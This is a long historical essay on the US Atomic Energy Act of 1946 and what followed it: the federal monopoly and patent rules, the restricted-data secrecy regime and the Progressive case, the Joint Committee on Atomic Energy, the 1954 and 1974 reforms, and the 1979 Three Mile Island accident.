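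The ore goes to a government plant. A chemical firm that knows how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel cannot own the plant or the plutonium, and it cannot avoid the law by setting up a plant abroad. It can run the AEC's plant for a fee and, with a licence, make specialised equipment for it. The firm may also have a small laboratory of its own that makes a few specks of plutonium, but the AEC owns that plutonium and has to pay the firm for it.

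Under the 1946 Act, an inventor who found a new way to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238 could not patent it or sell it on the open market if it had no other use. He would report it to the AEC and apply for an award. If the method depended on a new pump that food companies also wanted, he could patent the pump and charge them whatever they would pay. But he would have no patent rights over its use in the AEC's plants or in anyone's atomic research. He could keep improving his method, and other people's patents could not stop him from using their equipment in his atomic research.

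Finally, suppose a hospital wants radioactive isotopes to treat cancer. Isotopes are forms of an element with different atomic weights, and a reactor can make many radioactive isotopes by exposing ordinary materials to radiation. The hospital applies to the AEC, which must give preference to medical treatment and research and may supply the isotopes free. If the hospital doesn't meet the AEC's safety standards, the AEC will take the isotopes back. The hospital can also use fissionable material for treatment without a section 7 licence, but it cannot own the material.

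The hospital still could not get a compulsory licence to use a patent. Those licences were available only to companies with section 7 licences, which Congress had exempted hospitals from needing. The inventor of an atomic device for treating cancer, unlike the inventor of an atomic battery, could therefore charge hospitals whatever they were willing to pay. Newman and Miller blamed a drafting mistake. The AEC could have taken over the cancer patent and paid for it, but that was slower than the automatic licence a battery manufacturer would have had.

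### Why the monopoly was practical

Congress could create a federal monopoly fairly cheaply because the public had already paid for the Manhattan Project. The project had cost $2.2 billion, nearly three-fifths of the $3.75 billion loan to Britain that the House had just approved. In section 9, Congress directed the President to transfer the government's plants, materials, weapons, patents and contracts to the AEC. Andrew May told the House that the transfer would involve $2.25 billion worth of property, but he seems to have used the project's cost as the property's value.

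Newman and Miller cite testimony that inventors had already assigned the government all the principal inventions for which the project had sought patents. If private companies had owned the enrichment plants, as they now own most AI chips, paying the promised just compensation could have been extremely expensive.

The government also did not have to recruit a whole industrial workforce. DuPont had built and run Hanford for the Army, and General Electric replaced it in September 1946, a month after Truman signed the Act. The government owned the plant under both contractors, so it could use their engineers and managers without giving either company a claim to the plutonium. The AEC still depended on contractors to run its plants well, since it could not easily replace their expertise.

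The monopoly was also easier to enforce because fissionable material was scarce. Anyone who wanted to make the material outside the government's plants would have needed large amounts of uranium and specialised equipment, and the AEC could watch the ore trade and license the equipment makers. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, in *Atomic Energy Acts*, attribute the law's few procedural safeguards to fears that someone might divert material from the government's plants; Congress was much less concerned about accidents.

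### Was it socialism?

The bill's supporters were open about the monopoly. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Power* reported in June 1946 that the Senate had passed a bill, sponsored by members of both parties, for a government monopoly. Criticism grew in the House. On 17 July, Representative Jerry Voorhis of California argued that the bill gave every American business an equal chance to benefit from atomic energy. Dewey Short of Missouri replied, "Well, that is state socialism." In the same speech, he admitted that he had never been so confused and did not know how he would vote.

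The more detailed criticism was about patents. Forest Harness of Indiana said compulsory licensing would "socialize our patent system". He argued that investors would not pay for years of risky research if competitors could wait for a success and then demand a licence, while the original company bore the cost of every failure. He also thought companies would stop looking for alternatives to a patented device if they could pay to use it. Fritz Lanham of Texas, who had served on the House Patents Committee for more than 20 years, said the section would "sovietize" the system.

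Legal and manufacturing groups also objected. The American Bar Association supported a civilian commission but opposed compulsory licensing and the ban on certain patents. The National Patent Council, which represented small manufacturers, warned that inventors would sell their discoveries secretly to foreign agents. It also asked what would happen if scientists found a way to make copper fissionable. Although that was physically far-fetched, the question reflected a fair reading of the bill, because the AEC could add materials to the list, which would have affected any industry that used them.

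John Dienner, president of the American Patent Law Association, argued in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record that Congress could grant patents on plutonium production and still forbid everyone to produce plutonium. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not give the owner permission to use it. Forbidding production would not have kept the method secret, however, because the Patent Office would still have published it.

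Newman and Miller answered that the ban took almost nothing of practical value from inventors. The government was the only lawful customer for a plutonium process, and an existing law barred inventors from refusing to let it use their inventions. They pointed out that Britain had allowed compulsory licensing since 1883. When a former assistant commissioner of patents claimed that the section was taken directly from the Soviet constitution, they noted that an eleven-member Senate committee had drafted it and the Senate had adopted it unanimously.

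Senator Millikin's main argument in the House-Senate conference, as Atomic Insights recounts, was that the public had paid to develop the whole field and private companies should not profit from it through patents. This argument was strong for inventions from the Manhattan Project but weaker for devices that companies might later develop at their own expense. Harness's worry about investment applied mostly to those later devices.

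"Socialism" was an accurate enough description of plutonium production, because the state owned the plants and everything they produced. It fit the rest of the Act less well, since miners could sell ore at a profit, contractors earned fees, and Congress told the AEC to strengthen competition among private companies. Compulsory licensing, which caused much of the anger, could not help any private company until the AEC had issued its first section 7 licence. In 1954, before private nuclear power began, Congress loosened the patent rules and let companies own reactors.

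## How did the 1946 Act control information, and what did that cost?

The government's monopoly on plants and materials would have been much less secure if anyone who had worked in the plants could publish how to build them. In section 10 of the 1946 Act, Congress therefore created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the AEC decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

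### Secret from the moment of creation

For most government secrets, an official first decides that the information needs protection and then classifies it. But under the 1946 Act, anything that fitted the definition of restricted data was secret from the start, and the AEC had to act to release it. Quist calls such information "born classified" in *Security Classification of Information*.

The definition applied no matter who produced the data. Suppose a chemist in 1947 thought of a better way to enrich uranium, without government money or access to secret files. On this reading, her idea was restricted data as soon as she had it. She broke no law by working it out, but she could commit a crime by explaining it to someone else. Quist adds that she might not even be allowed to keep her own work if she had no security clearance.

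Congress never used the phrase "born classified". Physics World quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, as writing only that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that information on nuclear weapons is secret from birth. People who had to apply the rule were unsure too. An official report on the 1948 Sandstone nuclear tests, posted online by the human rights group ICAAD, defines restricted data as information that the AEC had classified, whereas the Act restricted information on nuclear weapons unless the AEC released it. According to the same report, officers did not know whether combining two items of ordinary military information could make them restricted data.

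Under the 1946 Act, anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation or injure the United States faced up to 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If they intended either result, the maximum rose to 20 years and $20,000. The worst cases could bring life imprisonment or death, as with unauthorized bomb-making. Spies who acquired the data faced the same penalties as people who disclosed it on purpose. Any prosecution required an express order from the Attorney General.

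Congress also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of AEC employees and of contractor staff who needed access to restricted data.

The AEC could declassify data whenever it chose, but Congress set no timetable and told it to consider only the harm from publication, not the benefits. The first report of the Committee on Declassification was itself classified, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's book. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, wanted more openness, but his position weakened after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British wartime team, confessed to spying. In 1954 Congress relaxed the test for declassification to "undue risk", which gave officials more room for judgement, and ordered a continuous review of what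 they could release.

### Why Congress gave up on free basic science

Quist explains that legislators found it hard to separate the basic science that McMahon's December bill left unrestricted from related technical information, and they came to see weapons, power and atomic science as largely inseparable. Designing a power reactor, for example, requires many of the same measurements as a bomb programme. Legislators also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection, and the 1946 spy case reinforced their worries.

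Physicists had already run into this problem in 1940, when Leo Szilard and others measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result was basic physics, but they kept it out of print because it showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator for a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If a law had exempted all basic science from secrecy, they might have learned the right answer.

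But the scientists withheld the result voluntarily. An admiral had told them in April 1940 that they could censor themselves if they wished and that the government would do nothing. By June they had a committee to review papers before publication. Authors could still get credit for a discovery, because journals would eventually print the paper with its original date.

In August 1945, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that explained much of the physics but held back the more important engineering. Separating the two was easier in one book than in a law covering every laboratory in the country.

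Part of McMahon's original aim survived in the Act. The AEC was supposed to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", and its research contracts could not restrict publication more than the law did. But Congress made the principle of free interchange subject to the policy of control.

### The break with Britain

British scientists had helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project, and a British team worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In August 1943, at Quebec, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or share information about it with others, without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they initialled a note that promised full collaboration for military and commercial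 purposes after the war, unless both sides agreed to end it.

Roosevelt did not submit either document to Congress, and most legislators knew nothing about them when they voted in 1946. Section 10 prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The criminal penalties covered helping "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies. An international agreement could override the Act only if the Senate approved it as a treaty or Congress approved it later, so Roosevelt's promises did not override it.

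McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec agreement. I doubt fuller knowledge would have helped Britain much. In May 1947 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC learned that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. Senator Vandenberg was furious, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information. Truman had been reluctant too. In April 1946, before either chamber had voted on the bill, he told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build atomic plants. The Act turned his refusal into a legal prohibition that later Presidents could not lift by themselves.

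In January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. They might well have done so even with American help, because they wanted a weapon that did not depend on Washington. Without that help, British engineers had to repeat much of the work that the Americans had already done, some of it alongside British colleagues. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The Soviet Union, the country that Congress had most wanted to delay, had tested its own three years earlier.

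Congress relaxed the ban in stages. In 1951 it allowed the President to share information on reactors and on producing fissionable material. Quist records that he needed a written recommendation from the National Security Council and had to determine in writing that the transfer would not endanger the country. The 1954 Act allowed more cooperation but still did not let the United States share bomb designs.

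The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the next month. Congress then allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. President Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a cooperation agreement the next day. Britain therefore regained full cooperation only after developing a hydrogen bomb without it.

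### The government against *The Progressive*

In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, using encyclopedias and other public sources. His editors at *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department had inherited the AEC's powers over restricted data, and officials replied that much of the article was restricted. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

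The government's lawyers relied on the 1954 Act, which had kept the 1946 definition of restricted data almost unchanged. They argued that much of the article had never appeared in print, and that the government could censor public information if someone combined it in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The editors answered that any diligent person could find the material and that other countries either had it or could get it. They said publication would help Americans debate nuclear weapons and show that secrecy did not protect them.

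Judge Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Courts normally presume that an order stopping publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had refused to grant one in 1971 against newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested that a court could stop a report of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared the article to such a report.

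Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning would justify stopping almost any article about nuclear weapons, because the harm is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the right to publish. The government had shown that the article might save another country time, but not that it would lead to a nuclear war. Warren had a better point when he said that readers did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy. But Morland's main claim was that an amateur could find the supposed secret, and he could hardly prove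 it without printing what he had found.

The Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the campaign against the May-Johnson bill, urged the two sides to settle. Warren offered them a panel of five mediators, but they did not agree to it. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to last until a full trial. He signed his formal findings two days later, on the day of the accident at Three Mile Island.

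The injunction was hard to defend because other people kept finding the same material. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on hydrogen bombs. Knoll's lawyers used the article as evidence in their appeal, but the court order barred Knoll from telling his audience whether it was accurate. Physicist Hans Bethe, whose affidavit for the government impressed Warren, had written about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950. The AEC had asked that magazine to cut several sentences, and 3,000 printed copies were destroyed. An expert for *The Progressive* cited the published version as a source.

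In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, since the injunction no longer protected anything. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The appeals court dismissed the appeal without an opinion, so Jonathan Hunt, one of Wellerstein's reviewers, is mistaken when he writes that it invalidated the concept of restricted data. The government had kept the article out of print for about six months, but by suing it had also told every foreign weapons programme that Morland was broadly right.

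### Did secrecy delay anyone?

Wellerstein writes that he does not know whether nuclear secrecy works, but concludes that "the value of 'secrets' appears overblown". By his account, Soviet spies did not speed up their country's first bomb by much, if at all, and the greater obstacles were the materials, the factories and the political decision to build a bomb. If stolen designs saved the Soviet Union so little time, keeping them secret probably could not have delayed its bomb much either.

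A smaller country with fewer experts may depend more on borrowed designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took plans for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from a Dutch contractor. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology to other countries. His example supports secrecy about how to produce fissionable material more than secrecy about how a finished bomb works. It also makes it easier to defend the AEC's request in the 1960s that four American companies stop their private centrifuge research. The companies complied, and the United States lost whatever they might have developed.

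Secrecy also did political harm. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues' roundtable, argue that the attempt to keep the bomb secret helped worsen relations with the Soviet Union and encouraged the hunt for disloyal Americans. They criticise Wellerstein for dismissing international control of atomic energy without examining it closely. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who wrote the introduction, doubts that Stalin would have accepted international control in the 1940s. Lebovic and Mistry also make an argument about democracy that does not depend on whether Stalin would have agreed. They accept that launch codes and details of bomb design may need protection, but object that officials also hid information citizens needed to judge nuclear policy.

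The constitutional question is still open. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the government's power over privately created information "constitutionally questionable". Employees who accept a clearance agree to limits on what they can say, but Morland had never agreed to any. Warren found the statute constitutional as applied to Morland, but only in a preliminary ruling by a trial court. Michael Falcone, another reviewer, suggests that officials often defended restricted data so fiercely because they feared a court might strike the system down.

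The government has used the power only rarely since then. Under rules adopted in 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately created information as restricted data, and they have to do it personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

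## How did Congress oversee the atomic monopoly, and why did it dismantle it?

Restricted data were secret, so most members of Congress could not check what the AEC was doing with the monopoly they had given it. In section 15 of the 1946 Act, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a small group of legislators who could see the secrets and oversee the agency for the rest of Congress. The committee outlived the AEC by more than two years.

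### One committee for both chambers

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Unlike most joint committees, which only study a subject, it could send bills to the floor, and Congress required every bill mainly about atomic energy to go to it. The AEC also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could question a decision before the agency made it.

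Congress does not seem to have planned a very powerful committee. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written in 2004 when some people wanted a similar committee for intelligence, notes that in 1946 the House did not debate the provision creating the committee and the Senate barely discussed it. Congress had not settled who would chair the committee or how it would report a bill.

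The Joint Committee's members routinely agreed on a single text and filed identical reports in the House and the Senate, and the second chamber usually accepted what the first had passed. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference, and the negotiators all came from the committee.

Secrecy gave the Joint Committee another advantage. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee also had about 20 staff, twice the limit that Congress had set in 1946 for most other committees.

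Starting in 1951, Congress added waiting periods. Before sharing restricted data with another country, for example, the AEC had to submit its plan to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. The committee rarely had to block anything formally, because the AEC usually consulted it first. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without passing a law, so a modern committee would not have the same veto.

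Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". They thought it got its way mostly by taking part in the executive's decisions, less often by passing laws. It had been fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing a cautious AEC to expand its programmes.

This efficiency disadvantaged other legislators, because they saw one finished bill instead of competing proposals, and the committee and the AEC settled many important questions in private. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Senator Mike Mansfield thought the AEC benefited from having one place to take its legislative problems. When he proposed a similar committee for intelligence, the CIA's *The Precedent of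 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* objected that controlling an executive agency was not Congress's job.

### Private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on owning reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) finds that few officials expected the country to need nuclear electricity soon, and that officials worried more about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of energy might drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

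The parties disagreed about who should build the reactors. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recount that Republicans on the Joint Committee had started drafting changes to the 1946 Act as early as 1950. Many Democrats thought only the government should run nuclear plants. The House passed the bill 231 to 154.

Congress also gave companies access to much of the technical information they needed, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The AEC now had to encourage a private industry and protect the public from its hazards while continuing to make bombs.

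Utilities were interested but cautious, because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories and to waive the charges for borrowed fuel for seven years. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to lead. The Joint Committee's Democratic majority was impatient, and in 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC build six reactors itself. Congress narrowly defeated their bill, but the AEC knew that Democrats might try again if private companies were slow to build.

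### The Detroit reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder has no moderator and is designed to turn uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it uses up its fuel. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the agency privately that too little was known to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

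The Joint Committee learned of the problem because two commissioners were defending their budget. In June, Strauss told a House appropriations hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Murray disclosed the panel's doubts. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if members kept it confidential, and the members refused.

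On 2 August the AEC approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who feared that waiting for better evidence would delay an important programme. The utilities would have to resolve the safety questions before they could get an operating licence.

Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, then proposed making the safety panel permanent by law. He also proposed requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications and hold a public hearing on every proposed reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes, but Anderson attached them to a bill on accident insurance that the agency badly wanted, and Congress passed the package in August 1957.

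The committee had changed AEC policy on licensing, though not the decision that started the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked some of its coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

### A limit on liability

The insurance bill became the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but the companies building reactors thought this was too little. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his firm would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress acted.

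Congress added $500 million of government cover for each accident and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed sum because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the AEC that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion of property damage. Unless Congress voted more money, the full $560 million would have covered 8 percent of that, with nothing left for deaths and injuries.

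Taxpayers therefore took on part of the risk of private plants, and accident victims lost the right to claim their full losses from the owners. In return, victims could claim from a much larger fund than a bankrupt utility could have provided. Walker and Wellock think the motive was mainly to promote the industry.

### Fuel and weapons

Until 1964 a utility could own a reactor but not the enriched uranium inside it. In August of that year President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let companies own fissionable material under licence. The government had plenty of it, and the AEC wanted the industry to run on ordinary commercial terms, with utilities paying for their own fuel stocks. From 1969 a utility could buy natural uranium and pay the AEC to enrich it. The 1964 law ended the government's exclusive ownership of the material, which had been central to the 1946 Act, but the government kept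 the enrichment plants and still decided who could hold the material.

The 1946 Act allowed the President to order the AEC to deliver atomic weapons to the armed forces without a vote in Congress. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* places the struggle over custody in 1948. That July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand over the bombs. The military argued that the people who might have to use the weapons at short notice needed to store and practise with them. Lilienthal opposed the transfer, and Truman refused it.

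Truman made the first exception in April 1951, during the Korean War, by ordering the AEC to give the Air Force the nuclear parts of nine bombs. Eisenhower ordered much larger transfers so that weapons would be ready at bases in the United States and abroad if the Soviet Union attacked without warning.

Changes in weapon design also made civilian custody harder to maintain. Crews inserted the nuclear core of an early bomb shortly before use, so the AEC could keep the cores while the military held everything else. In the later 1950s engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so the two could no longer be held separately. President Johnson transferred the last finished weapons to the military in 1967. The AEC still designed and built weapons, and only the President could authorise their use, but the military no longer needed a civilian agency to hand over weapons or cores before it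 could use them.

### Could one agency promote and regulate?

After 1954 the AEC's success depended on companies building reactors, and the same five commissioners decided whether those reactors were safe enough to license. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the years 1963 to 1971 calls this a "statutory conflict of interest". Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

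The Detroit permit is the clearest early evidence that the conflict weakened safety work. The AEC's own experts had identified the problem, but the commissioners granted the permit anyway because they wanted to show progress. Walker and Wellock conclude that officials were more willing to assume that safety questions would be answered than that anyone would build reactors.

The conflict also affected research. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held long public hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which flood a reactor with water if its normal cooling fails. Engineers from the agency's own laboratories testified that its proposed rules were not strict enough. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and some of the engineers complained that it had cut their work. The AEC adopted new requirements in December 1973.

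The AEC did take safety into account. It based its radiation limits on the advice of independent experts and openly admitted that accidents could happen. Walker and Wellock, who were both NRC historians, write that its early rules reflected the best information of the time. Its weakness was that when the evidence was incomplete, it tended to let construction begin and look for the answers later, after a utility had spent a great deal of money.

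The main defence of the arrangement was that qualified staff were scarce. After the Detroit dispute, Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether a separate agency should regulate reactors. They advised against it in 1957, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people just to regulate. That was a serious objection when only a handful of power reactors existed and most people who understood them worked for the AEC or its contractors. A separate regulator might have had to rely on the companies it was supposed to check.

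By the early 1970s the defence was much weaker. The AEC had a large regulatory staff that Congress could move to a new agency, and universities and utilities had trained many more nuclear engineers.

### The split of 1974

Congress also had a reason to break up the AEC that had little to do with safety. In June 1973, a few months before the Arab oil embargo, President Richard Nixon proposed a single agency to develop every kind of energy, including coal and solar power. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) presented the reorganisation as a way to manage this work more efficiently. An agency devoted to energy development would have been a poor place to license nuclear plants.

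President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme and the promotion of nuclear power, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. Congress gave up the advantage of keeping all the government's nuclear expertise in one agency in return for a regulator that did not have to promote nuclear power. The bill's sponsor, Holifield (White House, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*, 1974), had sat on the Joint Committee since 1946.

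### The end of the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee had a similar conflict of interest. In 1956 it exposed the safety panel's doubts, but that same year many of its members demanded faster construction. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's sense of mission set it apart from other committees even more than its unusual structure did. This shared sense of mission was useful while most of Congress wanted more nuclear power, but became a liability once legislators began to worry about accidents, waste and the spread of weapons.

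The Joint Committee's independence from the rest of Congress also bothered some members. In 1974 Congress passed a bill by Symington that required the committee's members to report to both houses every year, in unclassified form where possible. That year the House also gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

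The House took away the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee that September in *Public Law 95-110* (1977). The right to be kept "fully and currently informed" passed to whichever committees each chamber put in charge of a subject. Critics of nuclear power had more places to get a hearing, and Congress lost its single group of specialists.

At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, three main House committees shared jurisdiction over civilian nuclear power, under rules the House had adopted in January 1977. Interior and Insular Affairs and Interstate and Foreign Commerce both oversaw reactor regulation, while Science and Technology handled research. In the Senate, Environment and Public Works oversaw the NRC, and Energy and Natural Resources handled nuclear development. Each chamber now wrote its own version of any reactor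 safety bill, with no shared chairman or staff to settle the differences before the votes.

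## What went wrong at Three Mile Island, and what did the investigators recommend?

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday, 28 March 1979, in the newer of the two reactors that the utility Metropolitan Edison ran at Three Mile Island. The initial plumbing fault was fairly ordinary, and the emergency equipment would very probably have kept the core cool if the operators had left it running.

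### The first morning

The reactor had two separate circuits of water. Water in the first flowed through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which kept it liquid at around 300°C. It passed its heat through thin metal tubes to the water in the second circuit, which boiled and drove the turbine.

Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purified the second circuit's water, called feedwater. The pumps that supplied this water then stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but two valves on their pipes were closed. Someone had probably forgotten to reopen them after a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to notice the closed valves.

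Without feedwater to carry the heat away, the pressure in the first circuit rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, about ten seconds after it opened. It stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and twenty-two minutes.

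When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve's control was receiving power. Cutting the power should have closed the valve, but no instrument showed its actual position. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, a sign that the valve was still open, but it had leaked slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to turn off the unimportant ones.

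After two minutes the low pressure triggered another set of emergency pumps, which pushed about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators then made their worst mistake. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulated the pressure in the first circuit. That level was rising, which normally meant too much water. But the water around the core was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve at the top.

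Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make them lose control of the pressure. Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the water in the first circuit, escaped at an average of about 225 gallons a minute before anyone stopped the leak.

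By 5:41 the operators had also turned off the four main pumps that circulated water through the core, because steam in the water was making them shake badly. The top of the core was out of the water soon after 6 a.m. At 6:22 a supervisor who had come in to help suggested closing a backup valve, and the leak stopped. But much of the water was already gone, and the operators did not restore a steady flow through the core until that evening.

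The tubes that held the fuel were mostly zirconium, a metal that reacts with very hot steam to produce zirconium oxide and hydrogen. The reaction also gives off heat, which made the damage worse. About half the core melted, and some 20 tons of it flowed to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel but did not break through. Engineers learned the extent of the melting only when they lowered cameras into the vessel in the 1980s, so the investigators of 1979 and 1980 underestimated the damage.

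### The hydrogen and the governor's advice

Some of the hydrogen escaped into the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor, and burned there on Wednesday afternoon. The building withstood the burn. People in the control room heard a thud, but most did not realise what it was.

On Friday morning the plant released some radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem per hour just above the vent. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose. By coincidence, an NRC official at headquarters had just calculated 1,200 millirem per hour as a possible dose rate for people on the ground. His colleagues thought the measurement confirmed his figure and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh could not get a clear explanation. After speaking to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within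 five miles of the plant to leave. The NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, far more than he had advised to go.

Over the weekend, officials worried about a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and some NRC staff calculated that enough oxygen could build up within days to make the bubble explosive. They were wrong, because the water in this type of reactor already contains dissolved hydrogen, which recombines with the oxygen as it forms. Other experts had established this by the afternoon of Sunday, the day President Carter toured the plant.

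Many people had also just seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, which had opened 12 days before the accident. As J. Samuel Walker recounts in *Three Mile Island*, a physicist in the film claims that a melting core could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

### How much radiation reached people?

Officials estimated that the two million or so people living within 50 miles received an average radiation dose of about one millirem, roughly one percent of what they received from natural sources in a year. They estimated that the most anyone outside the plant could have received was under 100 millirem.

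To estimate the effect on cancer, the Kemeny Commission's experts added up everyone's doses, which came to about 2,000 rem. Scientists at the time expected a few fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem spread over a population, so the accident would probably cause less than one cancer death. About 325,000 people in the area would die of cancer anyway. The commission concluded that the main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress, especially among people living close to the plant and families with small children.

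Some researchers have questioned the dose estimates, partly because the monitors on the plant's vent went off the scale early in the accident. Around 1990 a team from Columbia University found somewhat more cancer near the plant but did not attribute it to the radiation. In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the data and argued that the Columbia team had ruled out radiation mainly by assuming that the official doses were right. This was a reasonable criticism of the method, but the official estimates also drew on dosimeters, devices that record radiation, already in place around the plant. University of Pittsburgh researchers who followed more than 32,000 nearby residents for about 20 years found no consistent evidence that the accident had raised cancer deaths.

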